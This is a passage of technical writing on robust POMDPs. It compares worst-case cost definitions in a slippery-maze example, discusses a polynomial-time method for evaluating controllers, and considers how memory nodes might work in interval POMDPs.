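However, Dave and colleagues define the worst case as the highest cost that any single step could have, while in a robust POMDP it is the expected total cost under the worst probabilities. In the slippery maze, the highest single-step cost is 1 for an agent that remembers the sign and 11 for one that guesses, however slippery the floor is. The agents' robust values are 9 and 14, and slipping accounts for 4 of each.

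Recent work on robust POMDPs has made more progress on evaluating controllers than on bounding the loss from merging memory. Kraske and colleagues prove in their 2026 paper that a controller's worst-case value is computable in polynomial time when observation errors can depend on the controller's node. Their method uses a two-step interval Markov chain, and their approximate implementations handle POMDPs with tens of thousands of states. But they start from a given policy, so their result doesn't bound the value lost in extracting that policy.

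A version for interval POMDPs would probably have to combine the two approaches, with each node predicting a set of probability distributions. It would also have to specify what nature can remember. If the slipperiness is unknown but fixed, every slip is evidence about it, so the set of plausible predictions should shrink as the agent walks. Two histories that look interchangeable under a single probability may then need separate nodes. If nature can choose again at every step, past slips don't help predict future ones, and the agent may need fewer nodes.
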